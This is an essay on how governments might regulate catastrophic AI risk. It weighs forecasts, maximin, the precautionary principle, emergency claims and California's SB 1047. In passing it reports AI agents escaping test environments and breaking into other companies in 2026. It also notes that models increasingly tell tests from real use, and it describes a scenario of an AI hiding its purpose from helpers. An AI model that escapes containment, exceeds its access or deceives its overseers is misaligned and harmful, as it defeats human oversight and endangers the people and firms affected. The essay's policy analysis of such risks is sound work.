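Imagine a great many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always gives the true probability. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% even to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is the better forecaster, but the difference hardly shows in their scores. With ε for G's floor of 0.01, the reasoning runs:

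- F and G treat events differently only when the true probability is below ε, which is a fraction ε of all events.
- On those events F's average advantage is roughly ε, so averaged over all events it is roughly ε², or one ten-thousandth. This assumes the logarithmic score, which rewards forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened.
- Luck gives each forecast's score a variance of about 0.1, so after N forecasts the typical error in a forecaster's average is √(0.1/N).
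- That error becomes small compared with ε² only when N reaches the order of 1/ε⁴, which is 100 million.

Under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between forecast and outcome, F would need about a trillion forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could ever detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates tiny risks.

This conclusion is too strong because it depends on F and G forecasting *different* events, as they do in the example. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and about a thousand questions on events with a true chance below 1% would be enough to tell them apart. A cruder check needs even fewer questions. Suppose G gives 1% to 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. If 1% were right, about three should happen, and there would be only a 5% chance that none did. So anyone who can collect a few hundred rare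 events of a similar kind can detect exaggeration.

No one can do that for human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that no track record can support an extinction forecast. The reason is the lack of comparable cases, which was their first argument, and the figure of a hundred million adds little to it.

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared them with the forecasts. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and superforecasters 2.3%. Participants' accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no correlation with how much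 long-run danger they saw.

Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone who used the tournament's numbers to prefer the superforecasters' low ones. That advice now looks weaker. The 2026 panel expected more danger if AI advances quickly, so a superforecaster who gave a low figure partly because AI progress seemed slow has a reason to raise it, though how far is again a matter of judgement.

Narayanan and Kapoor do support forecasts of nearer, more measurable events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Narayanan co-wrote, launched the institute's expert panel and collected monthly forecasts from 339 experts on questions such as how much of America's electricity AI will use. Such forecasts could help a legislature see how much time it has, even if they can't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

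### Beliefs that reasonable people can reject

Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is political and would apply even to a fairly good forecast, because nobody can opt out of a law based on it. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They particularly worry about burdensome rules that affect some people much more than others, such as restrictions on open models, which anyone may download and modify.

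Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that this principle would rule out a huge share of existing law. He is right if the principle requires every reasonable person to accept the belief behind a law. Legislatures set minimum wages and regulate cannabis even though reasonable people disagree about how minimum wages affect employment and how much harm cannabis causes.

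A milder version of the principle is easier to defend. It requires officials to be able to explain the grounds for a restriction to the people it burdens. "The median expert said 3%" is a poor explanation, and "Agents escaped a test environment and attacked two companies" is a better one because a developer who dislikes the resulting rule can at least examine the evidence and dispute it.

The principle also applies to developers, though Narayanan and Kapoor do not discuss this. If a company builds a system that might kill its neighbours, who are also reasonable people, it imposes a risk on them based on its own controversial belief that the system is safe enough. A government that stays out of the dispute lets the company act on that belief.

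### Estimating the steps

Tokson's main reply is that the probability estimates are less arbitrary than they look. A forecaster can break extinction into steps: people build AI more capable than humans, the AI's goals conflict with human goals, and humanity loses the conflict and dies out. Each step has some precedent. Machines already beat people at chess and Go, AI systems have pursued goals their makers did not intend, and humans have wiped out many less capable species. The forecaster then multiplies the probabilities of the steps to get the probability of extinction.

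Each step's probability is the chance that it happens if the earlier steps have happened. Someone who gives the three steps 90%, 50% and 50% gets 22.5%, while someone who gives them 50%, 10% and 10% gets 0.5%. Moderate differences at each step multiply into a 45-fold disagreement, so this method doesn't produce a number that everyone can accept. But it lets the two people see where they disagree and look for evidence on those steps.

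The last step, for example, is partly a question of physics and biology. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American policy research institute, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They chose not to assign probabilities. Vermeer reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Several engineered diseases together might come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of exceptionally powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

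The team concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about but not impossible. An AI would need to adopt the goal, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society had collapsed. This makes Tokson's comparison with extinct animals look weak, because few of those species numbered in the billions or lived on every continent, as humans do. The conclusion is less reassuring about disasters short of extinction, which the team left out.

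Tokson also overstates how worried researchers are. He writes that a majority of AI experts put the risk of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more, but the median answer to the general question in the 2023 survey was 5%, so at least half of those who answered it gave 5% or less.

Defenders of forecasting add that rough numbers are still better than words. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", which one reader could take to mean one in a thousand and another one in a billion. They use a number themselves when they need to be clear. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist with a 15% estimate of doom, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which puts their own limit for optimism at around 0.015%.

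Numerical forecasts can also show when people change their minds. In mid-December 2021 the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34%. By 11 February 2022, less than two weeks before the invasion, it had raised that to 70%. Wars have many precedents, so this success can't show that the same crowd would be right about AI. But a legislator could learn from a steep rise in one group's estimates, even without trusting their level.

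### Ignorance in both directions

Uncertainty is hard to use as an argument against regulation because it undermines every confident claim about the risk, whether the estimate is 10% or one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and even expect them to raise the risk of extinction. A reader asked beneath their essay how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They promised to make the argument in a later essay, but it can't rest on the evidence being too thin to support a view.

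A low forecast is also a poor reason to do nothing because it may already assume that people will act. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, a forecaster might sensibly give a low chance of disaster because governments would try to deflect it. It would be absurd to then cancel the deflection because the forecast was low. Similarly, some members of the 2026 panel doubted that an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Their optimism assumes regulation, so nobody can consistently cite it as a reason not to regulate.

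### Choosing without a probability

Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. The Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein believes such situations are real and may include AI, but he has no complete answer to them. He describes the closing paragraphs of *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) as a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists.

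Several rules exist for choosing a policy when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown, and an example shows how they differ. Suppose a government can leave AI alone, combine mandatory testing with emergency powers for itself, or impose a moratorium. The invented scores below measure how much better or worse off people end up than they are today.

| Option | AI proves safe | AI proves dangerous | AI proves safe, but a moratorium backfires |
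|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Testing and emergency powers | 95 | −600 | 95 |
| Moratorium | 10 | −50 | −1,100 |

*Maximin*, the rule that selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, favors the moratorium, because its worst outcome is −50, compared with −600 or −1,000 for the others. The rule does not depend on how likely the danger is.

Calculating expected value, as in the previous section, requires knowing how likely a catastrophe is. The calculation favours no new rules if the chance of danger is below about 1.2%, testing if it is between 1.2% and 13%, and the moratorium if it is higher. A government using this method would add no new rules if it accepted the 2022 superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, require testing if it accepted the AI experts' 3%, and halt development if it accepted the 2023 researchers' average of 16.2%.

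A *robust* policy does reasonably well whichever of these people is right. Here, testing is the robust policy. If the chance of danger is anywhere between zero and 10%, testing is never more than 5 points behind the best option, while doing nothing can be 35 points behind and the moratorium 90.

Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates, but they add that these should do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Testing would fail that stricter standard in the example, since it loses 5 points if AI is certain to be safe. Fire insurance would fail it too, since the premium is wasted if the house can't burn. It seems more sensible to accept a small loss if AI is safe in return for a large gain if it is dangerous. People who disagree about the risk can then still disagree about how large a loss to accept, but over a narrower range.

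Some measures pass the stricter test. Vermeer suggests cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse chemicals and watching for new diseases. These would help against an AI that was trying to cause human extinction, and they are worth doing even if no such AI ever exists.

### Precaution

The *precautionary principle* is the best-known rule for acting before the science is settled, but people use the name for different demands. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two versions. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, only stops them from using uncertainty as an excuse to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners issued in 1998, puts more weight on a duty to act.

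In the example, the Rio version of the precautionary principle removes one argument for having no new rules, that nobody has proved the danger. It doesn't help a state choose between testing and a moratorium. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* derives an international duty to regulate AI from precaution and the human right to life. Even if that argument succeeds, a state could claim to have met the duty with either policy.

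Sunstein raises a worse problem for strong versions of the principle in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*. He objects that they forbid every course of action, including inaction, because each carries some risk. They would forbid both an AI that might go wrong and a moratorium that might delay a cure, since both threaten health.

*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* formalizes this difficulty by proving that two plausible versions of the principle are hard to reconcile with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Intuitively, a rule that allows no increase in catastrophic risk, however tiny, would forbid most modern technology. But if the rule allows a tiny increase whenever there is a good enough reason, those increases can add up to a large one.

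When no one can say how likely a harm is, European Union law treats precaution as one reason to act, which officials must weigh against others. The EU's treaties make precaution a basis of environmental policy, and the courts have extended it to public health. In 2000 the European Commission advised officials to keep measures proportionate, consider the costs of both acting and not acting, and review the measures as the science improves. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists had not proved that it endangered people. The court also held that regulators may not act on a purely hypothetical risk based on conjecture.

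Under this approach, testing would be the easiest of the three options to defend. Whether extinction from AI is "purely hypothetical" in the court's sense is debatable and depends on how much evidence the law requires. The break-ins of 2026 have made it harder to call loss of control purely hypothetical, though the same may not be true of extinction.

Sunstein's own, narrower proposal is the *anti-catastrophe principle*, which reserves maximin for catastrophic risks to which no one can assign a probability. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, presents a version of it as the "Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle". Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls maximin generally "a terrible idea" for regulation because it is likely to leave people worse off, but describes four conditions under which it becomes attractive. In most of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis might well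 justify removing the worst case anyway, for instance because it is very bad and not improbable. Maximin adds something to cost-benefit analysis only under Knightian uncertainty, when probabilities can't be assigned.

### When the remedy has a worst case

Tokson thinks AI meets the conditions for maximin because its future is uncertain, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and the chance of that outcome is more than trivial. He would therefore choose precautionary regulation over waiting. In 2024 he saw California's SB 1047 as a small step in that direction.

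The last column of the table shows the main objection to this argument. Enforcing a moratorium would require inspectors who could enter any large data centre and a government that could stop anyone from training a powerful model. That government might secretly keep developing AI and use it to make itself impossible to remove. If that outcome scores −1,100, the moratorium has a lower worst-case score than the other two options, so maximin favours testing instead.

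Maximin's recommendation switched because somebody imagined a sufficiently terrible backfire, and no one had to show that it was likely. It would switch again if somebody imagined a would-be dictator taking over the testing agency. Because maximin ignores probability, it gives a one-in-ten danger the same weight as a one-in-a-billion one, and its recommendation depends on which side can imagine the worse outcome.

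Concentrated power is at least a serious worry, but experts mostly fear it as a product of AI itself. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave it a more than 10% chance of catastrophic consequences by 2030, even with "pragmatic" safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid AI progress, two more of the world's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Tyranny could therefore arise from unregulated AI as well as from the effort to regulate it, so it belongs in more than one row of the table.

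Bostrom stresses that delay could mean losing a cure, which raises the same difficulty. Sunstein is also wary of regulating a technology that offers some chance of a "miracle". Followers of maximin can't dismiss such benefits as speculative, because their rule ignores how likely outcomes are.

The natural way to repair maximin is to count only dangers that pass some threshold of plausibility. Tokson does this by requiring a "nontrivial" risk, which excludes the alien invasion that Narayanan and Kapoor use to tease forecasters. The threshold still requires a judgment about probability, but a less demanding one, since people who can't agree whether a risk is 1% or 20% may still agree that it isn't one in a billion. But the threshold has to apply to every danger in the table. The risk that a moratorium leads to tyranny may well pass it, while the same risk from a reporting duty almost certainly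 would not. Maximin with a threshold is therefore a much better argument for modest rules than for drastic ones.

Maximin also takes no account of reductions in probability, a weakness that matters more for extinction than for lesser disasters. The table assumes that testing reduces the damage from −1,000 to −600, but extinction can't be made less severe. If a law cuts its probability from 10% to 1%, the worst outcome is still extinction, so under maximin the law is no improvement. Tokson says that regulation is justified when it reduces a catastrophic risk. Most people would accept that, but a lower probability counts as a benefit only under a rule that uses probabilities.

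A government can weigh the two catastrophes against each other using only rough figures. With a 20% chance that AI is dangerous, the moratorium's expected value is 42 points higher than that of testing. That advantage disappears if there is also a 4% chance that the moratorium backfires, taken from the cases in which AI would have been safe. Advocates of drastic measures therefore have to show that such failures are very unlikely. This is a claim about politics, and history offers plenty of evidence for judging it, which is not true of most claims about superintelligence.

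### What cannot be undone

When the choices look about equally good, it can help to ask which mistakes people could correct later. Sunstein advises regulators who know little about an irreversible harm to buy an "option": to pay something now so they can still prevent the harm once they know more.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new system is dangerous. Releasing it scores 100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it isn't, for an average of −10. Waiting a year lowers the score by 5 points. If the developer learns from that year's research whether the system is safe, and releases it only if it is, the average rises to 85. If the research reveals nothing, the developer has lost 5 points and faces the same gamble. Waiting is worthwhile only if people will learn something in the meantime, which is why Amodei saw little use in a pause in 2023.

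Restrictions on open models are Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a sacrifice that governments would struggle to justify. But a developer that holds back a model this year can still publish it next year, while it can never recall one that thousands of people have copied. If the arguments for and against a release are otherwise balanced, that difference favours a short delay but not a permanent ban, which gives up the benefits without waiting to learn whether the danger was real.

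Irreversibility cannot always decide between two options, because caution also has irreversible effects. A patient may die before a delayed drug arrives. An agency with emergency powers may find reasons to keep them after the emergency, though lawmakers can guard against this by making the powers expire unless renewed by a vote.

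## When does a risk count as an emergency?

A risk's severity depends on how bad the outcome would be, and its urgency depends on whether waiting would lose the chance to prevent it. Waiting to learn more is a poor choice when a risk is urgent. In about a billion years the sun will make the Earth uninhabitable, which is extremely severe, but nobody has to act on it this century. A pan of burning oil threatens one kitchen, but the cook has only a few seconds to put it out.

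Anyone who calls AI an emergency is claiming that the risk is both severe and urgent, but it is easy to argue for severity and neglect urgency. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that when Senator Sanders used that phrase in the Senate on 2 December 2026, he cited the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton for a 10–20% chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades. That would be a terrible risk, but if most of it is far in the future, Congress has time to legislate carefully. Sanders gave better evidence of urgency when he quoted the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, as saying that there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. If attacks are increasing that fast, a defence that takes two years to build may come too late.

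### A formula from climate science

Climate scientists have had the same trouble with the word. In 2019 Lenton, Rockström and colleagues, in *Climate tipping points*, proposed a way to score an emergency:

E = p × D × τ / T

The first half is risk as insurers define it, the probability of the bad outcome (p) times the damage it would do (D). The second half is urgency, the reaction time divided by the intervention time (τ/T). *Reaction time* (τ, the Greek letter tau) is how long a society needs to put an effective response in place, and *intervention time* (T) is how long remains to prevent the bad outcome. A ship that needs 20 minutes to turn and is 30 minutes from an iceberg has a τ/T of 0.67. Lenton and colleagues conclude that "we have lost control" if the ratio is above 1, because the response then takes longer than the time left.

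Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, who co-wrote the paper, devised the formula and applied it to global warming. In Air Mail's *When is an emergency really an emergency?* (2019), he estimates that the world had at best about 30 years left to keep warming below 2°C and needed at least 20 to stop emitting carbon, which also gives 0.67. But he and his co-authors argue in the joint paper that the time left to prevent tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, may already have shrunk towards zero. So the score for 2019 is either 0.67 or far above 1, depending on which outcome people want to prevent. "AI catastrophe" has the same problem, because the botnet that Amodei fears and the extinction that Hinton fears have different values of T.

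### A reporting law and a treaty

The formula has to be applied to a particular response, because responses take different amounts of time. Suppose that a law making developers report incidents takes one year to pass and put into effect, that a treaty limiting the most powerful AI systems takes ten, and that 3, 10 or 30 years remain. All these inputs are illustrative, though the years remaining roughly match warnings people have given. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic helped set off the alarm of September 2026, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* recounts that his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that within ten years at more than 10%. Hinton has spoken of 30 years.

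| Time left (T) | τ/T for the reporting law | τ/T for the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.33 (two years to spare) | 3.3 (seven years too late) |
| 10 years | 0.1 (nine years to spare) | 1 (no time to spare) |
| 30 years | 0.03 (29 years to spare) | 0.33 (20 years to spare) |

If ten years remain, Congress could delay the reporting law until 2035 and still have it in force in time, but diplomats would have to start on the treaty today. Only the treaty is urgent, although both address the same danger. People usually talk as if quick, modest laws were the urgent ones. A reporting law may well be worth passing at once, but because it is cheap and useful rather than because it is urgent.

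The law could still be urgent for two reasons. Negotiators may need a few years of incident reports before they can agree on what to limit, in which case the law is the first step of the treaty and has the same deadline. The danger may also be spread over the whole period, so that every year without the law adds to the total risk.

The timeline changes the answer more than any other factor in the table. Even if three people agree on how likely and how bad the catastrophe is, one who expects it in 30 years will find the treaty premature, one who expects it in ten will find it pressing, and one who expects it in three will find it hopeless. The dates people quote are usually for the disaster itself, but the time to intervene ends earlier, perhaps years earlier if, for instance, the dangerous step is the release of a model that nobody can recall.

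Forecasts of these dates are no more certain than forecasts of the probability. In her 2022 essay *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Salamon wrote that she would not be too surprised if the period of highest risk was only a couple of years away, or more than thirty. A legislator this uncertain can still estimate the effect of delay. If T is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 30 years, a treaty begun today has a 74% chance of being ready in time, and each year of delay lowers that chance by about four percentage points. Delaying the reporting law by up to two years does not lower its chance of being ready in time.

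### Where the score misleads

The full formula has no threshold above which a situation becomes an emergency. A 1% chance of losing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. With 30 years left and one year needed for the reporting law, that risk scores about 2.7 million. A house fire scores 1.6 if four people inside have an even chance of dying and firefighters are eight minutes away with ten minutes to save them. Everyone would call the fire an emergency, but hardly anyone would say the same of a problem with 29 years to spare. Lenton and colleagues sensibly say that both risk and urgency must be high, but because the formula multiplies them, a huge risk can make up for almost no urgency.

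Worse, the highest scores go to cases where it is too late for the planned response to work. In the table, the treaty scores highest with three years left, when nobody could finish it in time, and the score rises without limit as T approaches zero. Lenton and colleagues point out that even in their worst case, people may still control how fast the damage builds up after a tipping point. A government that has run out of time for a treaty could likewise seek a quicker measure, such as an agreement between Washington and Beijing covering only the largest data centres, or look for ways to limit the damage.

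A ratio also doesn't show how much time there is to spare. The law with three years left and the treaty with 30 both have a ratio of 0.33, but the lawmakers have two years to spare and the diplomats have 20. Subtracting τ from T gives that spare time, so it is more informative than dividing.

*Climate Emergency Defined* avoids some of these problems by describing an emergency as a situation in which the normal ways of managing society and the economy cannot deal adequately with the risk. Combined with the two times, this definition implies that exceptional measures make sense when ordinary ones would be too slow and the exceptional ones would still be quick enough. If an ordinary treaty takes ten years and a hurried agreement takes two, the hurried agreement is justified when three years are left. It is unnecessary when 30 years are left, because the ordinary treaty would be ready in time,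 and it would come too late if only one year were left.

### Who is calling it an emergency?

No neutral party estimates the numbers in the formula before a politician calls something an emergency. *This is not an 'emergency'*, an essay on the climate, describes urgency as partly what a situation demands and partly something people feel. The formula is meant to measure what the situation demands, while campaigners work on how people feel.

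The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein therefore thinks that scholars should pay less attention to emergencies and more to *emergency claims*. *Emergency Claims and Democratic Action* (Rubenstein 2015) defines an emergency claim as a claim that a situation is an emergency, which particular people make to particular audiences against a particular background. The audience may accept, reject or ignore it. It also matters what accepting the claim would permit, and for AI this varies a great deal.

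In May 2023, The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* urged President Biden to declare a national emergency and put government-paid directors on the boards of AI companies. In *Slippery slop*, the former competition regulator Lina Khan objects that Amodei accompanied his warnings of September 2026 with a request for an antitrust exemption, so that AI companies could agree among themselves to slow down. Sanders's bill, the most drastic of these proposals, would make companies suspend work on advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety requirements, and would ban superintelligence permanently. Offenders could face decades in prison, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

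| Who made the claim | Main audience | Background | What it would license | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New Republic's essayist, 2023 | The president | The open letter asking for a pause | Government directors on company boards | No declaration |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Rival companies and Washington | The Hugging Face break-in | A slowdown agreed between competitors | Public support from rivals, "HOAX" from Trump |
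| Sanders, December 2026 | Congress and voters | Cyberattacks and the midterm elections | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | No vote |

Sanders's declaration has no legal force, because only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. His bill has not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September, but Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, expects it to return in January, when Democrats will decide which bills get a vote. The public seems more receptive than the Senate. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46% thought it significantly or moderately likely.

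Rubenstein calls emergency claims "Janus-faced", because the weak and the strong can both use them as weapons. In one of her cases, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called gun violence in Chicago in 2014 an emergency and complained that the city had no plan for reconstruction, while another commentator wanted the National Guard sent in. Khan's complaint about Amodei raises a similar concern, since Amodei is raising the alarm and runs one of the companies that would get the exemption. That is a good reason to examine the request closely, but it doesn't make the alarm false, and rivals who agree to slow down together may need legal protection.

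Rubenstein also worries about people whose situation is always bad. Emergency claims work best when they describe a break from normal life, so chronic suffering rarely qualifies. The climate scholar Mike Hulme raised a similar objection in *Climate Emergency Politics Is Dangerous* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019). He asked why governments were declaring an emergency over the climate but not over drug-resistant infections or economic inequality, and he feared that policy would narrow to a few headline indicators. For AI, this objection sharpens the worry that catastrophic risks distract from present harms. Surveys suggest that talk of extinction doesn't reduce people's concern about present harms. But tenants whom faulty software rejects week after week will never look like an emergency, and they may lose out if policymakers respond mainly to emergencies.

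Whom the audience believes also matters. Prospect points out that Coxon, a junior researcher of 27, was repeating warnings that had been in print since at least Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It argues that his posts had such an effect largely because people assume that those who build a technology must know best. Builders do know things that outsiders can't see, such as how an unreleased model behaves in tests, but they have no special knowledge of how long a treaty takes, and urgency depends partly on that.

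### Permission to break the rules

Scholars of international relations use the word *securitisation* for the process by which people come to treat an issue as a matter of security. According to *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), the theory holds that a political actor presents something as an existential threat to whatever the audience wants to protect, says there is no time to lose, and asks to go beyond the usual rules. If the audience agrees, it permits secrecy, emergency powers or other measures that it would normally refuse. The theory is about persuasion, so it applies equally when a false claim wins extraordinary powers and when a true one fails to win any.

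Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 American texts on AI from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. Some described a threat, with a clear adversary and a call for exceptional action. Others described a risk, with many diffuse causes that officials should manage through precautions and safety margins. Biden's 2023 executive order mostly used the language of risk. The researchers favour that language because they expect it to produce more durable policy and more cooperation between countries. They may be right, but patient risk management is a poor response to an actual attack, and counting and interpreting words can't show which language leads to better laws.

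Governments can take exceptional measures against AI without claiming that it could cause human extinction. In June 2026 the Trump administration banned the export of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos and Fable 5, on national security grounds. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which stopped defence contractors from using its products. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) left open whether the export order was legal. Three months after the ban, Trump was calling the destruction of humanity by AI a hoax.

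Those two framings lead to nearly opposite policies. The natural response to a rival country with powerful AI is to keep the models away from it and build faster. But if the AI itself is the danger, the rival is in danger too and has to be part of the solution. Curi (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* that Sanders, who fears for humanity, has called for working with China on safety. A legislator who votes for "emergency action on AI" without settling which danger it should address may get the policy meant for the other one.

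### How long will it last?

Salamon wrote her essay for people who were putting their lives on hold because of AI, but her two principles also suit governments. One is that the right response depends on how long the emergency will last. Skipping a night's sleep may be sensible for someone with five hours to finish a task, but not for someone with a year. A legislature similarly gains time now and risks problems later when it skips hearings, shortens public consultation or suspends review by the courts. This does little damage over two weeks, but over ten years it leaves the country with a decade of unchecked law.

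This makes emergency powers an awkward fit for AI. The treaty in the table could be urgent, because diplomats must start now, and still take ten years of ordinary work.

Salamon's other principle is that people should give up their general abilities for an emergency only if they know how to deal with it. A family that will lose its home unless it pays the mortgage knows exactly what to do, so taking on exhausting extra work may be worth it. In 2022, Salamon thought nobody knew this clearly what to do about AI. She recommended building skills, trust and experience that would help in many possible futures.

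Knowledge of what to do has since improved in some areas. After the break-ins of 2026, everybody knows that developers should seal their test environments properly, so an emergency order to do so would rest on solid knowledge. Nobody knows enough to write a similar order for controlling a superintelligent system. Advocates of a pause can reply that a pause doesn't require such knowledge, because its purpose is to give people time to acquire it. Salamon herself lists slower AI progress among the things that would help.

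### False alarms and missed ones

Sanders expected people to call him an alarmist. He granted that the fears might be misplaced, but told the Senate that he "would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). In 2026, several critics responded to this kind of argument by pointing to Covid.

Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, warns against rushed regulation. He thinks existing laws, modified where necessary, can deal with AI. He sees it as a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence, not one thing that needs one regulator. Roger Bate's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* develops the comparison with Covid in more detail. By Bate's account, governments used worst-case models to justify extreme interventions and treated dissent as immoral. Temporary measures then became long-term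 policy, and officials who had staked their reputations on them had a lot to lose by admitting mistakes. He expects institutions to behave the same way if they come to see AI as an existential threat.

But Covid was a real emergency, which killed 7 million people in three years according to CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. Bate believes governments did too much for too long in response. That is a reason to be careful about emergency measures, but it is little evidence about whether the danger from AI is real. His claim that emergency powers outlast their purpose has some support. A 1945 law let Michigan's governor extend an emergency indefinitely until the state's supreme court struck it down during the pandemic. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both cases also show a democracy correcting itself, although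 only after governors had used the powers.

The pandemic can just as easily illustrate a missed warning. Early in 2026, one writer compared the state of AI to the first weeks of Covid, when most people carried on as normal while infections multiplied. RealClearWorld (2026) objected that he could not explain how AI would do harm, apart from taking jobs. That was a fair criticism in February. By the end of July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both described how their agents broke into other companies, so a writer making the comparison today could at least describe one other way AI could do harm.

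CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, including 1960s predictions of mass famine. A list of failed warnings will always make the next warning look foolish, because it leaves out the ones that came true. CSIS's list oddly includes a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time. That number was too high by CSIS's figures, but masks and ventilators stockpiled because of the prediction would have been very useful within months.

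Whether a false alarm is worse than a missed emergency depends mostly on the measure the alarm would prompt. A false alarm that leads to a reporting law creates some needless paperwork, while one that leads to a permanent ban on superintelligence may deprive people of cures. "Better safe than sorry" is therefore a much stronger argument for the law than for the ban. Because the harm from a missed emergency may be irreversible, a modest chance of a real one can justify accepting many false alarms, provided each does little harm.

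Audiences stop listening to repeated alarms. No catastrophe has occurred in the more than three years since The New Republic published its call for a declaration. A sceptic will count that as a false alarm, and a believer will answer that there was more time than it seemed. Neither can prove the other wrong, because the essay gave no date and named no event that would settle the question.

### Questions for a legislator

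A legislator who hears that AI is an emergency can put four questions to the person making the claim.

1. *What do we lose by waiting six months?* The answer should name a measure, how long it takes and what closes the window. "The risk is enormous" is an answer about severity. "A company plans to release a model in March that can break into hospitals, and nobody can recall it afterwards" is an answer about urgency. If the honest reply is that nothing much would be lost, the legislator can use the six months for hearings.
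2. *What would show that the alarm is false?* Amodei's window for a catastrophic botnet closes in September 2027. If much more capable agents are in wide use by then and careful monitoring has found no attempt at anything similar, people should worry less about that danger. Opponents who call the danger a hoax owe an answer too.
3. *Who decides when it ends?* It should be someone who gains nothing from its continuing. That rules out an official whose powers depend on the emergency, and a company that enjoys a legal exemption for as long as it lasts. Rules for ending it are easiest to agree on before anyone knows who will hold the powers.
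4. *Could preparation now replace emergency powers later?* Preparation shortens reaction time. Suppose that five years remain and a treaty takes ten years from a standing start, so that τ/T is 2 and the treaty would come too late. If governments already had trained inspectors, a draft text and a tested way to verify what happens inside data centres, the same treaty might take three years, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. Congress can pay for all of that without declaring an emergency, or even agreeing that there is one.

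## How much evidence should a law require?

Governments can prepare cheaply without proof, but a law that binds developers needs stronger justification, and nobody can prove that a catastrophe is coming before it arrives. Bengio and colleagues say this *evidence dilemma*, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long, arises because AI systems can gain new abilities quickly, while researchers need time to find out how those abilities affect society.

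The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. By the end of 2025, researchers had robust evidence about AI-generated media and cybersecurity, but only modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory about dangers that depend on future abilities. Testing new models may not fill this gap, because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

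Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues reviewed research published before December 2025 and judged that AI systems could not yet permanently escape human control. Five months after their review came out, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in doesn't refute their judgement, but a legislator who relied on the review that summer would have missed the most important warning sign so far.

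### California's SB 1047

The best-known fight over how much evidence a law needs took place in 2024, when the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047). The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Similar damage by an AI system acting largely on its own also counted.

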